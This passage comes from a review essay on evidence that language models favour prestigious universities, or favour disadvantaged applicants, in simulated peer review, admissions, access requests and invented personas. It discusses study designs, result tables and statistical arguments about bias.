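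Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on rejection for unpublished papers, because more of them are close to the borderline. Human reviews suggest that this is reasonable. Zhao and colleagues sorted the institutions of authors who submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 into ten tiers. Among papers that were already public before review, those from one tier higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to receive an average rating of at least 4.5, but only 0.3 points more likely to receive at least 7. Some of this difference reflects the quality of the papers, but it shows that a small change in ratings would matter more around 4.5 than around 7.

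### Nine models and sixteen institutions

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used far more papers and models. They chose twelve ICLR submissions from each of 21 subfields, half of them accepted and half rejected, and attributed each to a single invented author. The author worked at one of eight highly ranked institutions or one of eight lower-ranked ones. Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so every paper gave 16 × 16 = 256 comparisons between the two groups. The models rated papers from 1 to 10. For rejected papers, the comparisons came out as follows:

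| Model | Higher-ranked institution scores higher | Lower-ranked institution scores higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3% | 10.4% | 74.3% |
| Mistral Small | 14.3% | 4.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0% | 10.7% | 75.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.4% |
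| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 2.8% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions, for both accepted and rejected papers. This is the best evidence that the direction of the effect is general. But ties were by far the most common result, and the effect is modest. If every win were by one point, the average prestige gap would be 0.19 points out of ten for Gemini and 0.03 for Llama 70B. These figures are based on the hard ratings; the soft ratings tied less often.

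For four of the models, the researchers then converted the ratings into accept or reject decisions. They used each model's ratings without author details and the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7 per cent to set a cut-off for that model, then counted how many papers crossed it when they added an affiliation.

| Model | Accepted papers moved to rejection: higher-ranked / lower-ranked | Rejected papers moved to acceptance: higher-ranked / lower-ranked |
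|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3% / 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 21.4% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 16.7% / 10.3% |

Most of these changes occur with either kind of institution. The effect of prestige is the difference within each pair of figures, which ranges from about 2 to 7 percentage points and favours the higher-ranked institutions in all eight pairs. For Gemini, 9 more of the 126 accepted papers lost their place with a lower-ranked affiliation than with a higher-ranked one. These effects are larger than the one Howell and colleagues found, probably because many of the papers were near the cut-off and ratings in whole points can change only in large steps.

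### Country and prestige

The highly ranked institutions were MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich, a Max Planck institute in Germany, and Peking and Tsinghua universities in China. Half of the lower-ranked ones were in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which had no institution in the highly ranked group. The researchers also matched authors' names to the institution's country. Replacing MIT with Midlands State University therefore changed the country and the author's apparent nationality too, with Liam Smith becoming Tatenda Moyo, for example.

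The other four lower-ranked institutions help to separate these influences because they were in the United States, China and Germany. If the models were responding mainly to poorer countries, these four should have done much better than the rest. Rostock, in Germany, had the best record of the lower-ranked group in four models. But Savannah State, in the US state of Georgia, had the worst record in five of the nine models, below every African university. Its authors had the same names as those at MIT, so neither their names nor their country can explain that result. Prestige might explain it, but Savannah State is also a historically Black university, and its name may act as a proxy for race.

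### What the reviews mention

Some reviews refer to the author's affiliation directly. In its review of a paper on self-driving cars, Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and gave the paper a 6, compared with an 8 when the affiliation was Peking University. The paper already contained its experiments, so the author evidently had the resources to run them. In a review of a theoretical paper, QwQ suggested that because the author was from MIT, "maybe the work is more likely to be rigorous", although a reviewer can check the proofs in such a paper.

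These passages don't reliably show the direction of the effect. In two reviews, QwQ wrote that Savannah State "might not be a top institution, but that shouldn't affect the review". One of the papers scored a point lower with that affiliation than with Tsinghua, and the other scored a point higher than with ETH Zurich. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose the excerpts as illustrations and don't report how often models mentioned an affiliation. The excerpts therefore show that a model can use a university's name openly, but not how much of the average gap comes from this.

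### Economics papers and famous authors

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. The models rated each paper as a submission to one of the five most prestigious economics journals, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as it is). Each paper had one anonymous version, six that named a university and twenty that named an author. The elite universities were MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics. The others were the University of Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Chulalongkorn University in Thailand.

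The first three columns of figures below show the average change from the anonymous version. For comparison, the last column shows how much lower the models scored papers from journals ranked 26th to 50th than papers from the top 25.

| Model | Elite universities | Other universities | Famous male economists | Lower-ranked journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.30 |
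| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.23 | −0.13 |

The gap between the two groups of universities ranges from 0.09 to 0.16 points on a six-point scale. That is small, but it is 30 to 70 per cent of the gap between the two groups of journals. The models had not seen the journals' names, so the gap between journals presumably reflects the quality of the papers.

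This design can't separate the effect of prestige from that of country, because every elite university was in the United States or Britain and every other one was elsewhere. Nanyang also ranks very high worldwide, but the researchers put it in the second group because its economics department is less well known. Including a regional American or British university in that group would have made the result much easier to interpret.

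An author's fame affected scores more than their university did in three of the four models. In the fourth, Claude, famous economists' names had almost no effect. The other three also scored papers lower under the names of famous women than under those of famous men. The researchers describe this as a penalty for women, but they used the names of real economists, who differ in reputation and field as well as gender.

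Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found that an author's record could matter more than the institution. They gave the same author either 100 publications at leading conferences or none. When GPT-4o mini reviewed accepted papers, the author with 100 publications scored higher in 43 per cent of comparisons at a highly ranked institution and 52 per cent at a lower-ranked one, and never scored lower. Similarly, in the hiring experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, a famous journal counted for much more than a famous university.

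Newer models also respond to reputation. Zhao and colleagues tested five recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 600 ICLR papers. They described the author either as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" or as a senior one with over 100,000 citations. Four of the five models scored papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as senior. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested two models by describing a paper as coming from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution", and scores were about 0.25 points higher with the first description. Both experiments may overstate the effect of a plain affiliation because they stated the author's or institution's standing outright, whereas a model that sees only "Bridgewater State University" has to judge that standing itself.

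*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the main null result. It tested two openly available models on 165 ICLR papers submitted after the models' training had ended. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores averaged 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral Large's averaged 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concludes that affiliation had no influence, but the models' scores also barely varied with the quality of the paper. When reviewing papers without their figures, the models gave average scores of between 7.0 and 7.2 both to those that human reviewers clearly wanted to reject (human average 3.4) and to those they clearly wanted to accept (6.8). The small gaps between affiliations are therefore weak evidence that the models were unbiased. The obscure institutions were also invented, so the models could not have learned negative associations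 with them.

### The argument from identical text

Howell and colleagues argue that when a paper's text stays the same, the university's name adds no information about it, so a lower score is bias. The researchers know that the two versions are equally good, but the model reads only one at a time and has to estimate its quality.

A reviewer who can't judge a paper perfectly could learn something from the affiliation, if papers from prestigious institutions are better on average. Similarly, a doctor might consider a patient's age when interpreting an unclear scan. A researcher could then get two diagnoses by attaching two different ages to the same scan, but that would not show that the doctor was wrong to consider age.

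They may well be. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) cites evidence that an institution's standing predicts how productive and prominent its researchers become. More directly, Zhao and colleagues looked at ICLR papers with no public version before the decisions, whose authors reviewers could not easily look up. Human ratings of these papers rose by 0.05 points for each step up the ten tiers of institutions, or 0.45 points from bottom to top. Under the formula for statistical discrimination, the reviewer should add only part of that difference:

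adjustment = (1 − g) × 0.45

where g is the reliability of the reviewer's own reading. If g is 0.5, the adjustment is 0.225 points, and if g is 0.9 it is 0.045. A prestige gap of 0.19, the rough figure for Gemini, would be reasonable in the first case and about four times too large in the second.

No one has measured g for these models, but it is probably well below 1. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into papers, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicted the results. The two models caught 12 per cent of them, and 22 per cent when told to check for inconsistencies. On this argument, the worse a model reads, the more we would expect it to rely on the affiliation, and an editor might reasonably decide not to use such a model to score papers.

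Howell and colleagues mainly reply that the content in their experiment is identical, but that doesn't help a reviewer who sees only one version. They also answer a different objection, that an editor might turn down a paper while waiting for a better one from a famous laboratory. GPT-4o-mini had no queue of papers and no limit on how many it could accept, and waiting for better papers would not explain lower quality scores. This is a good reply to that objection, but a reviewer who is unsure how good a paper is would give a lower score even without a queue.

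A better reason to reject the use of affiliation is that several reviewers may each make the same adjustment. If g is 0.5 for one reading, it is 0.75 for the average of three independent readings, so the editor should give the institution's average a weight of only 0.25. If all three reviewers have already given it a weight of 0.5, it also has a weight of 0.5 in their average score, which is twice what it should be. An editor who wants to use the affiliation can do so once, after collecting anonymous reviews. Another reason is that a model may start from exaggerated averages, as the CVs invented for Howell and colleagues suggest.

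The editor's penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent in biology and 0.5 per cent in the physical sciences. This pattern offers little support for the idea that the editor used affiliation carefully, as information. If affiliation is most informative in laboratory-heavy fields, the penalty should be largest in biology.

A more direct test would vary how much of the paper the model can read. Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed Gemma between 0.1 and 100 per cent of each anonymous paper. Its ratings barely followed journal rank when it saw 1 per cent of the text, but followed it clearly at 50 per cent. If a model uses the affiliation to make up for missing information, the prestige gap should shrink as the model reads more. If the gap stayed the same, it would be hard to defend as a response to missing information.

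Deciding whether the adjustment is the right size would require data on how papers turned out. Researchers could have a model score anonymised real submissions, then test whether adding the authors' affiliations improves its predictions of which papers hold up. The size of any improvement would show how large the prestige gap in scores should be, and if there is no improvement, any gap makes the scores less accurate.

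Citations are the easiest outcome to collect, but they are not a good measure of a paper's quality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Laband and Piette, who found that journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with connections to the editor, and that those papers were also cited more. The editors may have been good at finding strong work among people they knew, or well-connected authors may attract citations for other reasons. Papers from famous universities may likewise be cited more because they are better or for other reasons. Replication by other laboratories would be a better measure, since an author's affiliation affects it much less than it affects citations.

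## Simulated admissions and access decisions

Two large experiments found that models often strongly prefer less advantaged people. In one, models decided which students a college should admit, and in the other, they chose which of two researchers would receive a paper, a dataset or a CV. Neither experiment varied the university a person had attended or worked at, so the results don't contradict the small prestige gaps found in hiring and peer review. They show that a sign of disadvantage can help a candidate, but it is unclear why a less prestigious university usually doesn't.

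### College applicants with similar grades

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, invented 30,000 applicants to American colleges. They used statistics from the Common App, an application form shared by many colleges, so richer applicants tended to have higher test scores and more extracurricular activities, as in real life. Each profile listed grades, an SAT score, activities, leadership roles and awards. It also gave four signs of family background: whether the applicant was the first in their family to go to college, whether they qualified for a low-income fee waiver, whether their high school was public or private, and their home ZIP code.

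Four small open models (Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) played admissions officers at 60 real colleges, from Harvard to Chicago State. They answered 4.8 million requests with only "admit" or "reject", and explained their decisions in about 240,000 others. Llama rejected almost everyone when it gave no explanation, so the table leaves it out.

The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of admission (the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection) for applicants in the same fifth of academic performance. The first figure in each cell is for decisions without an explanation and the second for decisions with one.

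| Feature | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in family to attend college | 1.89 / 1.38 | 5.75 / 3.54 | 10.30 / 7.22 |
| Fee waiver | 2.25 / 3.67 | 2.04 / 1.70 | 1.86 / 2.10 |
| Public high school | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
| ZIP code one fifth richer | 1.06 / 1.12 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Academic performance one fifth higher | 2.73 / 2.74 | 2.94 / 1.58 | 2.45 / 2.08 |

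These preferences are very large. For an applicant with a 10 per cent chance of admission by Qwen2, being the first in the family to attend college would raise that chance to 53 per cent. This has the same effect as moving up 2.6 quintiles in academic performance (log 10.30 ÷ log 2.45). The equivalent was 1.6 quintiles for Mistral and 0.6 for Gemma. In real admissions, by contrast, Chetty and colleagues found that the most selective private colleges favoured applicants from the richest families over others with the same test scores.

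Nghiem and colleagues write in their abstract that asking for an explanation amplifies the preference for low-income applicants. Their regression mostly shows the opposite. The advantage of being the first in the family to attend university fell in all three models, while the advantage of a fee waiver rose in two and fell in one. With Mistral, however, academic performance also counted for much less when the model explained its decisions, so being first in the family counted for more relative to performance than before, the equivalent of 2.8 fifths. The one clear effect of asking for explanations was that Llama began to admit students at plausible rates. It also favoured applicants who were first in their family, multiplying their odds of admission by 3.38.

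In their explanations, the models often cited a lack of hardship as a weakness. According to GPT-4o-mini's classification of 60,000 explanations, they counted the lack of first-generation status against almost half of the applicants whose parents had attended college. Llama rejected one privately educated applicant to Amherst College partly for "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values". The decisions also favoured applicants with signs of hardship, which is consistent with the explanations, although a stated reason may not be the real one.

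The only information about the applicant's own school was whether it was public or private, and private schools had a slight advantage in most cases. Harvard and the other named colleges were the ones the applicants wanted to enter, so the experiment did not directly test how these models would treat a Harvard graduate.

### A professor who can grant one request

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, each model saw a single request from a researcher in a richer or poorer country. Every model approved every request, so the team could not detect any preference. They then made the professor choose between two people who differed only in country, one from the "Global North" and one from the "Global South", a category that mostly covers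 poorer countries but also includes Qatar and Singapore.

The main experiment paired each of 32 northern countries with each of 80 southern countries, giving 2,560 pairs, and tested every pair in both orders for requesters of four academic ranks. The table shows how often each model chose the southern requester. The figures for each order are medians across ranks and types of request. The last column is an estimate for two countries with the same income per person.

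| Model | Both orders | Northerner listed first | Southerner listed first | Equal national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 73.5% | 92.3% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 68.2% | 81.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 4.6% | 51.9% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 11–13% |

The three large proprietary models favoured people from the Global South, and the two small open models favoured people from the Global North. All five were more likely to choose the person listed first, and this effect was very large for Llama. But order cannot explain the whole split, because Gemma chose the northerner in about 75 per cent of decisions in which the southerner was listed first.

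National income explains most of the large models' preference. If a southern country was ten times richer, the odds of the models choosing its researcher were nine to ten times lower. They almost always chose researchers from Rwanda and Uganda, but when the southern country was richer than the northern one, as with Qatar and Greece, they chose its researcher only 38 to 44 per cent of the time. Few pairs had similar incomes, so the estimates in the last column depend heavily on a small group of unusual countries. At equal income, GPT-4o seems to have favoured the northern researcher, while Gemini may have kept a weak preference for the southern one.

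Income had little or no effect on the small models' choices. They justified choosing northerners by citing, for example, a strong academic tradition and better research networks, which suggests that they treated the country as a sign of academic quality. They also chose Monaco and Liechtenstein, which are very rich but have little research, less often than other northern countries. But the models gave their reasons after choosing, so these may be rationalisations.

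In a second experiment, the professor chose between an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of its 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so about 95 per cent of the time. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets, but the tenured professor for the CV. Llama also preferred PhD candidates for articles and datasets. Many of Gemma's choices changed with the order of the options. The models rarely chose the undergraduate, and in 353 of the 355 cases where they did, the undergraduate was listed first.

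So this isn't simply a preference for junior people. It may partly reflect the wording of the request, which described the PhD candidate as "conducting dissertation research" but gave no purpose for the postdoctoral researcher or the professor. Models cited the dissertation in 89 per cent of their explanations for choosing the PhD candidate.

The forced choice also limits what the main experiment can show. The two requests were identical apart from nationality, so a model that had to choose could base its choice only on nationality or position. Claude declined to choose in 3.3 per cent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory. An email assistant that handled requests one at a time, as the models in the pilot did, might approve them all and never act on a preference between nationalities.

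Human researchers are much less generous. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) posed as PhD students and emailed published researchers. When they asked for datasets, 14.5 per cent of researchers replied if the student's university ranked around 150th in the world, and 12.4 per cent if it ranked below 1,000th. When they asked for articles, the university's rank made no detectable difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers look harder at who is asking for data because sharing it takes more effort and trust. The large models' preference for poorer countries was also weaker for datasets than for articles, perhaps for a similar reason.

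### Need and quality

The direction may change because models treat signs of need differently from signs of quality. "First-generation student: yes" describes an obstacle that a model can make allowances for. "Bridgewater State University" mentions no obstacle, so a model may read it only as weak evidence that a graduate is less able or a paper less good. Existing experiments only partly support this hypothesis.

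The admissions results fit this explanation fairly well. Openly stated hardships had large positive effects, while a poorer ZIP code and a public school, which only hint at hardship, mostly had slightly negative effects. Llama 3.1 favoured applicants who were the first in their family to attend college, but in the other experiment, where it saw only the names of two countries, it usually chose the richer region. Model size alone cannot explain that difference. A small model might make allowances for hardship that a profile states, without inferring hardship from a country name such as "Uganda".

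Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, provide some evidence that stating a trait openly affects models' answers. They asked eleven models questions that the text gave no basis for answering, such as which of two people has trouble remembering things. Open models gave stereotyped answers over six times as often when the text implied a trait (by mentioning wrinkles, for example) as when it named the trait (by calling someone old). The traits included poverty. The right answer was still "unknown" when the text named the trait, so the experiment shows that naming a trait makes models more cautious, but not that it makes them compensate.

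In the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, the large models weren't told that a requester was poor, but inferred it from the country and made allowances. This doesn't fit a simple contrast between stated and implied cues. University names can sometimes help in a similar way. Iso and colleagues, for example, found small positive effects for some historically Black colleges.

Other experiments found that openly stated disadvantage counted against people. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as school counsellors. When the models had almost no other information about a student, the label "low-income" lowered their ratings of the student's prospects after graduation by 0.59 points on a four-point scale, compared with an unlabelled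 student. The label "affluent" raised them by 0.39. The results varied by model, and GPT-5.2 showed very little bias.

Advice can follow the same pattern. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a Mistral model recommended universities whose reputation score was 41 per cent lower for students labelled "low-class" than for those labelled "high-class". *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave simpler explanations of science and mathematics to students from low-income families, and often to those at less prestigious colleges. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated hiring committees, an openly stated career gap also aroused suspicion, even when it had little effect on who got the job.

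Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A counsellor who rates a student's prospects is predicting an outcome, and low income does predict a less prestigious career. An admissions officer or the simulated professor is allocating something scarce, and need can be a reason to give it to someone. The same label might therefore lower a prediction but raise the chance of receiving a benefit. The advice can still do harm, because a student who hears only about less reputable universities may never apply to the others.

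When Adamczyk and colleagues added average grades and attendance to the profiles, the average effect of socioeconomic labels fell from 0.31 points to 0.08, as we would expect if the models had used the labels to make up for missing information. The college applicants' profiles already contained grades and test scores, yet the preference for disadvantaged applicants was still very large. Those models seem either to have favoured need in itself or to have given more weight to the same grades when an applicant had faced greater obstacles.

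In the closest existing test of both cues, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache combined prestigious and less prestigious universities with richer and poorer countries. Even for scholarships, where compensation should be most likely, the estimates slightly favoured the prestigious university (by 0.160 points out of ten) and the richer country (by 0.090), though neither was distinguishable from zero. No profile stated that a candidate was poor, and the models scored candidates one at a time, so the result doesn't rule out compensation for stated need.

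### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would use applicants for a postgraduate scholarship with identical grades and work samples. Half would have a degree from Harvard and half from Bridgewater State. Separately, some profiles would say that the applicant came from a low-income family, some would only hint at it (for instance, with a night job at a supermarket), and some would contain a neutral sentence of the same length. The models would rate each applicant's ability and, in a separate session, decide who should get the scholarship. The possible explanations predict different scholarship decisions:

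| Explanation | Effect of Harvard's name | Effect of stated low income |
|---|---|---|
| Models reward both quality and need | Helps | Helps |
| Models favour high status | Helps | Hurts |
| Models favour the disadvantaged | Hurts | Helps |

If the task matters, low income should help an applicant more in the scholarship decision than in the ability rating. If openness matters, the plain statement should help more than the night job. The researchers should test models of several sizes from the same family, because AlDahoul and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and alignment tuning. They should also allow ties and run each side-by-side comparison in both orders.

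Another version would describe both applicants as coming from equally well-off families. A model might treat a Bridgewater State degree as a sign of lower family income and raise the graduate's score to compensate, which would hide part of its preference for Harvard. Suppose Harvard leads by three points when the profiles omit family income, and by five when both families are well off. The two-point difference would suggest that the model had been compensating in this way, and that an ordinary swap of university names understates the weight it gives to Harvard's academic reputation.

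## What models write about universities, and how training text could teach it

When a model invents a person, rather than scoring a résumé that already names a university, it has to choose the university itself, and its choices show which universities it associates with which careers. In the main experiments of this kind, models chose elite universities far too often. Researchers usually attribute this to the text that models learn from. That explanation is plausible, but different features of the text would have different effects on how models judge people.

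### Invented employees at technology firms

Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet invent employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft in six jobs, from software engineer to vice-president. Each short profile included a name, a gender and a university. The researchers collected 144 profiles from each model and counted mentions of Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard. They report that these universities appeared 72.45 per cent of the time, compared with 8.56 per cent in real data.

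The real data came from LinkedIn. Ranjan and Gupta filtered each company's members by job and university, then divided the number linked to the four universities by the total in those jobs. The 8.56 per cent is therefore a share of LinkedIn members in six jobs at three firms. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache later described it as a share of "real enrolment", which is wrong because the four universities teach well under 1 per cent of American students.

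The 72.45 per cent is a count of mentions, not people. The models mentioned the four universities 313 times in 432 personas, and someone with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley and a master's from Stanford counted twice. That is how GPT-3.5 could score above 100 per cent:

| Career level | LinkedIn | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6.96% | 108.33% | 70.83% | 18.75% |
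| Middle | 16.58% | 112.50% | 54.17% | 33.33% |
| Senior | 22.87% | 129.17% | 93.75% | 31.25% |
| All | 8.56% | 116.67% | 72.92% | 27.78% |

The overall benchmark is also too low for a fair comparison. The models generated equal numbers of personas at each level, but most of the real employees had entry-level jobs, which pulled the LinkedIn average down. Weighting the three levels equally raises the benchmark to about 15.5 per cent, so the models mentioned elite universities at nearly five times the benchmark rate, not more than eight times. Gemini was much closer to reality than the others. At the senior level it mentioned the four universities 15 times in 48 personas, compared with an expected 11, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

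The exaggeration was greatest for junior jobs. On LinkedIn, elite universities were more than three times as common among vice-presidents as among entry-level employees. The difference was much smaller in GPT-3.5's output, which gave ordinary software engineers an education that would be unusual even for a vice-president.

A model could produce skewed personas even if it had learned the correct proportions. Suppose it has learned that 5 per cent of a firm's engineers went to Stanford and that no other university accounts for more than 3 per cent. Software that always picks the most likely university would then say that every invented engineer went to Stanford. A persona is also meant to be typical, so the most common university is a reasonable choice when only one persona is requested. To find out what proportions a model has learned, researchers would have to read its probabilities for each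 university or ask it directly what share of the firm's engineers went to Stanford.

These models are now old, and the personas do not show how the models would have scored real applicants. But personas can affect hiring directly. If a recruiter asks a model to describe the ideal candidate and then searches for people who match, the search may include Stanford even though the recruiter never asked for it.

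### Eight thousand invented academics

Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write five synthetic CVs for each combination of name, university and field from their peer-review experiment. The model first generated each person's doctoral university, rank, tenure status and number of publications, then citation figures, and finally the fictitious publications, 216,420 in all.

| Average per academic | Harvard and Stanford | Regional universities |
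|---|---|---|
| Publications | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| Citations per paper in its first year | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Impact factor of journals published in | 4.2 | 2.7 |

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. Howell and colleagues report the differences in total citations and tenure (a permanent post) as regression estimates. Converted into ratios, these estimates mean that academics at Harvard and Stanford had 3.8 times as many citations and 26 times the odds of having tenure.

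Much of the gap in publications may come from a gap in seniority. Academics with tenure averaged 64 publications, compared with 14 for those without it. The averages for academics without tenure are identical to those for assistant professors, the most junior rank, so the model evidently gave tenure to everyone above that rank and to nobody in it. It therefore tended to make the Harvard academics senior and the Bridgewater State ones junior, and senior academics have had longer to publish. Comparing academics of the same rank would show whether the model still gave those at Harvard more publications.

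In reality, tenure is more common at universities that do less research. NCES's *Percentage of degree-granting postsecondary institutions with a tenure system* (2022), a table from the US government's education statistics office, gives the share of full-time teaching staff with tenure at institutions that offer it. These are the figures for 2021–22:

| Staff | Universities awarding doctorates | Universities awarding mainly master's degrees |
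|---|---|---|
| All staff, public | 44.7% | 54.6% |
| All staff, private non-profit | 40.5% | 50.3% |
| Full professors, public | 87.2% | 98.5% |
| Associate professors, public | 72.2% | 90.2% |

Harvard and Stanford are private universities that award doctorates, while Bridgewater State is closer to the public master's universities, so the relevant figures are about 40 and 55 per cent respectively. One likely reason for the difference is that research universities employ many lecturers, researchers and hospital doctors on fixed-term contracts, some of whom have the title of professor.

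The comparison is rough. NCES counts any institution that awarded at least 20 doctorates in a year as doctoral, so the category includes many universities very different from Harvard. The table also leaves out part-time staff, who rarely have tenure. The *Data Snapshot* from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) includes them. In autumn 2023, about 51 per cent of academics at the leading research universities had jobs with neither tenure nor a path to it, compared with about 83 per cent at colleges that mainly offer two-year degrees. The pattern among full-time staff therefore does not hold when part-time staff are included. Still, none of these figures comes close to a 26-fold difference in favour of prestigious universities.

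The model may have reversed the pattern because people write much more about Harvard's eminent professors than about its lecturers on annual contracts. But the researchers also labelled each university as high or low prestige and told the model to take prestige into account when it invented citation figures, so the citation gap is partly a result of their instructions. The gaps in tenure and publications are better evidence of the model's own associations, because for those the instructions only asked for realistic and consistent answers, although the label was still in the model's input. Repeating the experiment without the label would show how much the label mattered.

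The model also gave all 8,000 invented academics doctorates from just 71 universities, and 99 per cent of them had studied at a major American research university or one ranked in the world's top 100. The faculty study by Wapman and colleagues showed that real academics come from a wider range of universities. As with the invented engineers, this could reflect a mistaken picture of academia or just a tendency to choose the most likely names.

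### Which universities models recommend

A model's choice of university can also affect where people study. In a survey reported by Education Week (2026), American teenagers said they used AI to discover and compare colleges, and a quarter had ongoing chats with AI tools about their search.

*Where Should I Study?* tested such advice with three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Invented students of 40 nationalities asked each model for three universities where they could take a master's degree and had "a good chance of acceptance". Between 52 and 80 per cent of the recommendations, depending on the model, were for universities in the United States and Britain. These two countries have 19 per cent of the 1,503 universities in the world ranking the paper used. The ranking also includes 46 Indian universities. Llama recommended one of them, and the other two models recommended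 none.

The students had asked for a university likely to admit them, but Llama's recommendations had an average reputation score equivalent to about 180th place in the world. When the researchers also asked for universities accessible from the student's own region, the average score fell sharply in all three models. Llama's fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models could therefore name less prestigious universities, but seldom did so without a request like this.

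Part of this pattern may be reasonable. The students wrote in English, and many people who study abroad want a course taught in English. A spring 2026 test by the media-monitoring company Meltwater found that Stanford and Harvard dominated models' answers about alumni networks and future earnings, but they may well be good answers to those questions.

### From documents to a preference

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which for each word is

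loss = −log(probability given to the word that actually came next)

If 40 in every 1,000 passages like "the engineer graduated from" continue with Stanford and one continues with Bridgewater State, the model minimises its average loss by giving these names probabilities of 0.04 and 0.001. It thus learns how often people write about each university's graduates, which can be very different from how many graduates each one has.

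The most obvious imbalance is that famous universities appear more often. This could explain why models put them in so many personas, but it does not by itself explain why a model would give their graduates higher scores. Here is an invented collection of documents about graduates:

| University | Successful careers | Other careers | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 400 | 100 | 80% |
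| Bridgewater State | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A model that learned from these documents would give a Harvard degree to ten out of every eleven successful people it invented. But it would have no reason to rate a Harvard graduate more highly, because success is equally common among graduates of both universities. Inventing a persona depends on the probability of a university given a successful career, whereas scoring a résumé depends on the probability of success given a university. The frequency with which graduates of each university appear in the training text would therefore not be enough to explain a prestige gap in scores.

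A model's preference for prestigious universities could come from the words that surround each university's name in training text. If Harvard often appears near "award-winning" or "founder", and Bridgewater State more often appears in course listings and local sports reports, a model will predict more favourable words after Harvard's name. When the model later scores a résumé that mentions Harvard, the same association could make a high score more likely.

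Models can learn which universities are prestigious more directly from ranking lists, which websites repeat every year. To predict the next name in a list of the world's best universities, a model has to learn their order. It also learns opinions, because the lists are partly subjective. The widely used QS ranking, for example, draws partly on surveys of academics and employers.

Biographies add another distortion, because people mostly write them about those who have achieved something. Suppose writers produce r times as much text about each elite graduate as about each other graduate, and that elite graduates make up a share s of a profession. Their share of the text is then

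share of text = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

If s is 7 per cent, the LinkedIn figure for entry-level jobs, and r is 10, elite graduates would take up 43 per cent of the text. Even if r is only 3, they would take up 18 per cent, close to the share Gemini produced for those jobs.

However, selective coverage can also work against the prestigious university. If journalists report on a Harvard graduate's small start-up but notice a Bridgewater State graduate only after a major success, the Bridgewater State graduates they cover will be more accomplished on average. A model that learned only from such articles might rate Bridgewater State graduates more highly. Whether biographies teach a model to score Harvard graduates higher depends on who gets covered from each university, so this step in the usual explanation needs its own evidence.

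### Accurate, distorted and copied

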